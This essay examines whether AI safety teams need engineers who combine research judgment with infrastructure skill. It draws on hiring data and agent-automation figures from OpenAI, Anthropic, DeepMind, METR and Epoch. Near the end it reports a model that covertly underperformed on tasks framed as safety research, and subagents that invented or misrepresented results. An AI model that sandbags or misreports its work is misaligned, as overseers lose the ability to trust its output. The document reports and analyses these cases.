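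These cases show people starting to learn the other skill, but not becoming strong in it. Contribution statements can identify people who did both kinds of work, but they don't show how those people learned to do it. For example, János Kramár clearly did both on the Gemini probes, but the statement doesn't record which he learned first or how long the other took.

Companies could hire for research judgment and then teach systems skills, which people learn faster because feedback comes sooner. An engineer can often tell within hours whether a change made training faster, whereas a judgment about which project to pursue may take a year to test. Conmy's remark supports the opposite order, since a mentor can supply some of the judgment a fast engineer lacks at a weekly meeting but can't make a slow researcher faster. Both approaches may be right at different stages. A mentor's judgment is enough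 for a ten-week project, but a hybrid engineer eventually has to notice problems that no mentor has pointed out.

Fewer engineers may have experience maintaining large production systems in five or ten years. Many first learn this work at large technology companies, and SignalFire (2026) found that entry-level hiring at twelve of those companies had fallen by about 65% since 2019.

### Scarce combination or scarce seniority

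High pay is weak evidence that the combination of skills is scarce. Anthropic's alignment role pays at least $350,000, but it requires only some research experience, and experience with clusters and complex shared codebases is optional. Anthropic may instead be paying for engineering experience, general ability or the chance to keep someone from a competitor.

A better test is to compare jobs at one employer. If employers pay a premium for the combination, a joint role should pay more than a specialist one. METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* role, advertised in December 2025, offered $250,000–450,000. Its specialist role, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, offers $328,000–579,000. In 2024, METR also offered more for engineering, with up to $420,000 for research engineers and $365,000 for research scientists. The ranges overlap and may cover different levels of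 experience, and security engineers are hired in a separate job market. But METR doesn't appear to pay extra for both skills, while it openly offers much more to very experienced researchers.

Long searches are just as ambiguous. METR promised $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for the joint role, so it evidently found the job hard to fill. It posted another research role, *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (2026), on 10 March 2026, and a job board still listed it on 12 June. The listing may have stayed up because nobody suitable had applied, because METR was hiring several people, or because nobody had removed it.

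Senior engineers are in strong demand well beyond AI safety. SignalFire reports that senior roles without management duties are a growing share of hiring at technology companies, and that the best-paid people in them now earn as much as directors or more. Safety teams would have to pay heavily for experienced people even if the work didn't require research judgment. An employer could test whether the shortage is of experienced people or of people with both skills by recording why its experienced finalists fail. The combination is scarce if the engineers mostly fail on research and the researchers mostly fail on infrastructure, whereas if nearly everyone with enough experience passes both parts, the shortage is of experienced people.

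## How much of the job AI agents can do

Employers will need fewer hybrid engineers if AI agents can do the work. Coding agents already write and run much of the code at the leading AI companies. If they could do all the infrastructure work, a researcher with good judgment who uses an agent might replace a hybrid engineer. So far, agents are much better at some parts of the job than at others.

### Six phases of AI research

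Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that people do at a frontier AI company and groups them into six phases. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs, and its descriptions are too broad to track how far AI research has been automated. The table applies Epoch AI's phases to the experiment on flawed rewards:

| Phase | In the experiment on flawed rewards | Skill it mainly needs |
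|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose the question; later, add runs, enlarge the model or stop | Research judgment |
| Design | Define dishonesty, plan the baseline, specify the training system | Both |
| Build | Write the sandbox, the flawed tests and the training code | Infrastructure |
| Run | Keep training healthy and the processors busy | Infrastructure |
| Analyze | Work out whether the model is dishonest or the pipeline is broken | Both |
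| Communicate | Report the result and how far to trust it | Research judgment |

Epoch AI doesn't assign skills to the phases, so the last column is only a rough guide. The phases are also broad. "Run" includes watching training runs for problems, operating the hardware and keeping the product stable for customers, and an agent may be good at one of these and poor at another.

Epoch AI also rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (it works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the output.

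### What agents do at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures measure running time, including time agents spend on bad ideas. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science.

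OpenAI sorted the text and code its agents produced into Epoch AI's phases. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, output had grown in every phase, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of it.

This suggests that agents do far more building and running than deciding, but it doesn't show how much they influence decisions. OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision takes very few of them. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens of training code and then uses 100 to advise stopping the run, the advice is 0.5% of its output, even if the team follows it.

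Agents have clearly taken over some of the help that infrastructure engineers used to give. Researchers now post less in one of OpenAI's main channels for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't believe they have moved to another channel staffed by people. OpenAI also reported that several teams noticed falling attendance at their office hours for researchers with technical problems, and that one team stopped holding them. Fortune (2026) reported instead that several teams had stopped.

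In November, OpenAI published new estimates of how often agents finish a delegated task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Delegated task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
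| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25%, August to mid-October |

Serving means running a model for its users. The last two rows are both infrastructure work, but agents' ability differs between them. Agents can often replace someone who watches a training run overnight, but much less often someone who writes the software that generates the rollouts.

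The 75% of tasks outside the 25% can include some that an agent finished after a person corrected it, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is misleading when it describes the result as a 75% failure rate. In OpenAI's September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

### How OpenAI counts a success

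For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent rather than human graders to classify the outcomes of these tasks, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcomes it couldn't determine.

This probably leaves out much of the work that needs research judgment. Whether code for a sandbox runs is usually clear within hours, but it may take months to learn whether an agent's suggestion for the next experiment was good. The success rates are therefore better evidence of how well agents build and run software than of how well they make research decisions. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so it may have treated uncertain cases differently in them.

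The other problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that their choices may have changed. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and don't improve at all between March and October. If researchers learn to delegate mostly routine tasks, the success rate can still double:

March: 26% routine, 74% unusual → 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%

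October: 72% routine, 28% unusual → 0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10% = 46%

The figures could also understate how much agents improved if the tasks within each time band became harder. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. The mix of tasks has almost certainly changed in some way, because use has grown so quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI could separate improvements in agents from changes in the tasks by giving its current agents the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

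### Records from two other companies

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Agents made the other 12% or so alone. That share isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI's figure covers tasks that a researcher chose to give to an agent, while Google DeepMind's covers code changes, including ones that nobody would have tried to delegate.

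Anthropic rates its own AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale. Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that AI developers publish such figures regularly.

A Chinese news story, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The rise from under 1% to 26% could overstate the change if many tasks moved from just below level 4 in February to just above it in August. The share of work at level 3 or above in both months would show whether the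 change was gradual, but the story gives it only for August.

None of this shows whether research as a whole has become faster. Evaluators spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

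*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result makes it likely that agents help a great deal, but it doesn't show whether they help by choosing better experiments or by building and running them faster.

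### Two research projects without a researcher

Controlled tests can separate engineering skill from research judgment, but many give agents a score to improve and so test little of the judgment. On METR's RE-Bench, an early test with seven machine-learning engineering problems, agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better with eight.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review its work, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

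One paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it was designed for. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that could delegate work to subagents. It had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for running the model, additional credit for GPUs, and web access.

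The agents finished all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the persona paper 2 and the other paper 1. Epoch AI's phases show where the agents did well and badly:

| Phase | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Decide | Proposed directions much like the authors' own early ideas, but gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours |
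| Design | Tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data |
| Build | Wrote all the code, including scripts for reproducing the results |
| Run | Carried out hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing |
| Analyze | Caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse one finding, but drew conclusions that were far too broad |
| Communicate | Wrote dense, heavily hedged papers that exceeded the conference's page limit |

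The agents showed some research judgment. Experts found their first ideas reasonable, and the agents checked surprising numbers. They were weakest at judging how much evidence was enough. The persona agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours the first method gave some encouraging results and the agent dropped the other two.

The other agent tried six ways of detecting unusual data, rejected them all within 14 hours, and argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this "a huge leap". If one of the six methods would have worked but a small test had only a 30% chance of showing it, the agent would have rejected that method 70% of the time and wrongly reached the same conclusion.

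Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five ways in which they failed:

- They misjudged the standard that publishable research has to meet.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of finding a better experiment. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of self-review.
- They repeated and corrected individual experiments but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
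- They used less than half of the budget for running the model, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.
- They gradually stopped following instructions, such as the minimum time for exploration and the limits on length.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the problems that the authors later raised, but mixed them with minor ones. An agent that gives twenty criticisms equal weight may fix nineteen and leave the fatal one. An experienced researcher would probably start with that one, and might see that the rest no longer matter.

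### How much the two projects prove

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, a possible bias that they disclosed.

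To try to rule out the software around the model as the cause, they repeated the project on unusual data with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own coding software. That agent did find a real dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending its whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Twelve collaborators made predictions before seeing the results. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. Researchers can evidently underestimate agents' engineering ability even when they correctly predict the agents' weaknesses in judgment.

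Newer models do better on many benchmarks, but Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tested six recent models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Epoch AI graded the models by hand against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on its index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, though.

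On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check its own report may not help much. Epoch AI mostly studies AI progress and doesn't train frontier models, so these tasks are a better test of judgment and analysis than of large-scale infrastructure skill.

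### Why the engineering results differ

The agents in the shadow evaluations finished all their engineering work, but OpenAI's agents finish only a quarter of their inference and serving tasks without help. Both results can be right, because the work and the measures are very different.

The agents in the shadow evaluations wrote most of their code from scratch, so no other team depended on it and they could organise it however they liked. Their repositories were rather untidy. An agent that changes OpenAI's serving software probably has to understand a large codebase that many people wrote, and avoid breaking parts of it that the task doesn't mention. Employers told MATS that many human developers also struggle in codebases of that size.

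The persona agent trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used only three GPUs at a time for its larger experiments. It never had to split a model across several machines or keep a sampler and a trainer synchronized over weeks of reinforcement learning. The shadow evaluations therefore show that agents can do ordinary research engineering, but they hardly test the large-scale skill that distinguishes a hybrid engineer.

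Success also meant different things. A research script succeeds if it produces a correct number once. Serving code has to produce correct numbers every time, quickly, for requests of any length. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had six days in which to try again, while OpenAI's estimate leaves out tasks that needed a person's help. If each attempt at a task has a 25% chance of success, the attempts are independent, and the agent can tell when it has succeeded, then:

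chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

An agent that fails three times out of four can therefore still finish nearly everything when it has plenty of time and a clear test. Some infrastructure work has such a test. In an essay on their study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues note that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems faster and more efficient. The 25% may partly reflect serving tasks that lacked a complete test of success.

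### The case that infrastructure skill becomes cheap

One forecast is that agents will make infrastructure skill plentiful but leave research judgment scarce. The success rates support this forecast, and employers are already adapting. Google DeepMind, for example, allows agents in all its engineering interviews. On this view, a safety team should hire people who choose good experiments and have agents build them.

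A small calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the agents' success rate. Take again the case in which every experiment needs a change to the infrastructure. A hybrid engineer makes the change in one day, and a researcher who relies on a busy specialist gets it in three and a half. Now suppose that an agent tries each change first, takes a tenth of a day, and leaves its failures to the hybrid engineer or the specialist:

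days per experiment = 1 + 0.1 + share of changes the agent can't make × days for a person to make the change

In 60 working days, that gives roughly:

| Changes the agent completes | Experiments by a hybrid engineer | Experiments by a researcher who waits for a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 30 | 13 |
| 25% | 32 | 16 |
| 46% | 37 | 20 |
| 79% | 46 | 33 |
| 100% | 55 | 55 |

The percentages come from OpenAI's figures for different kinds of task, so they are only illustrative. At 25%, the hybrid engineer still does twice as many experiments as the researcher. At 79%, the hybrid engineer does only about 40% more, and an employer might decide that a long search for someone with both skills is no longer worthwhile.

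If a hybrid engineer splits the week evenly between infrastructure and judgment, and agents make the infrastructure work 100 times faster, the whole job takes 50.5% as long as before, and nearly all of that time goes to judgment. The job becomes only about twice as fast, which is why Kirgis and colleagues expect the slow parts of research to limit the gains from automating the rest.

### The case that someone still has to check

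The calculation assumes that people notice when an agent has failed. The opposing forecast is that they often won't notice, and that engineers will still need both infrastructure skill and research judgment to check agents' work.

If the team studying flawed rewards asks an agent to stop training from collapsing, the agent might add the mismatch filter that discards long, honest attempts. Training would become stable, every software test would pass, and a classifier would probably record a success, but the experiment would be ruined. An agent can make twenty such changes in the time a person used to need for one.

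Checking may take only a small part of the week and still require engineering skill. If it takes a tenth of the original working time in the example above, it accounts for about a sixth of what remains. An employer who hired for judgment alone would have nobody to do it. According to the employers MATS interviewed, the skill needed for checking is also why senior engineers get more from AI tools than juniors. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an earlier set of interviews, lists one possible obstacle to automation as researchers' need to know the details of how their experiments work.

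Work that AI produces quickly can need a lot of checking, even in mathematics, where proofs are easier to check than training runs. OpenAI published a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

An agent may also do worse work than it could. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% in similar tasks presented as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose the difference. People who judge agents' safety work therefore need to know enough to tell a bad idea from a good idea that an agent carried out badly.

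Agents can do some of the checking, which weakens this forecast. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden experiments to make their papers look better. A team could also ask an agent to list every attempt a filter discards and to count cheats separately. But somebody first has to realise that the count matters, and in these projects the agents were worst at deciding which problem mattered most.

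The two forecasts differ mainly on whether someone can check infrastructure work without being able to do it. A researcher who couldn't write a faster communication routine could probably still check one by comparing its output with the old routine's. But when a filter's effect depends on the research question, someone first has to think of what to compare. A safety team could therefore need fewer people who write distributed training code but still want one or two who understand it well enough to suspect errors.

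### How long judgment will stay scarce

Both forecasts assume that people will keep an advantage in research judgment, but OpenAI's researchers are unsure they will. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

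Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, which makes it difficult to forecast from the trend. Shadow evaluations are unlikely to run out of questions because researchers keep writing new papers, but each evaluation takes days of an expert's time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their shadow evaluation with more papers and stronger models, which would show whether judgment is improving as quickly as engineering has.

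So far, OpenAI has put more staff time into safety while its agents have become much better at research tasks. Staff contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes, the largest absolute increase among the research areas OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving its agents. Some of that demand may be temporary, and the figures don't show how many of the people were hybrid engineers.
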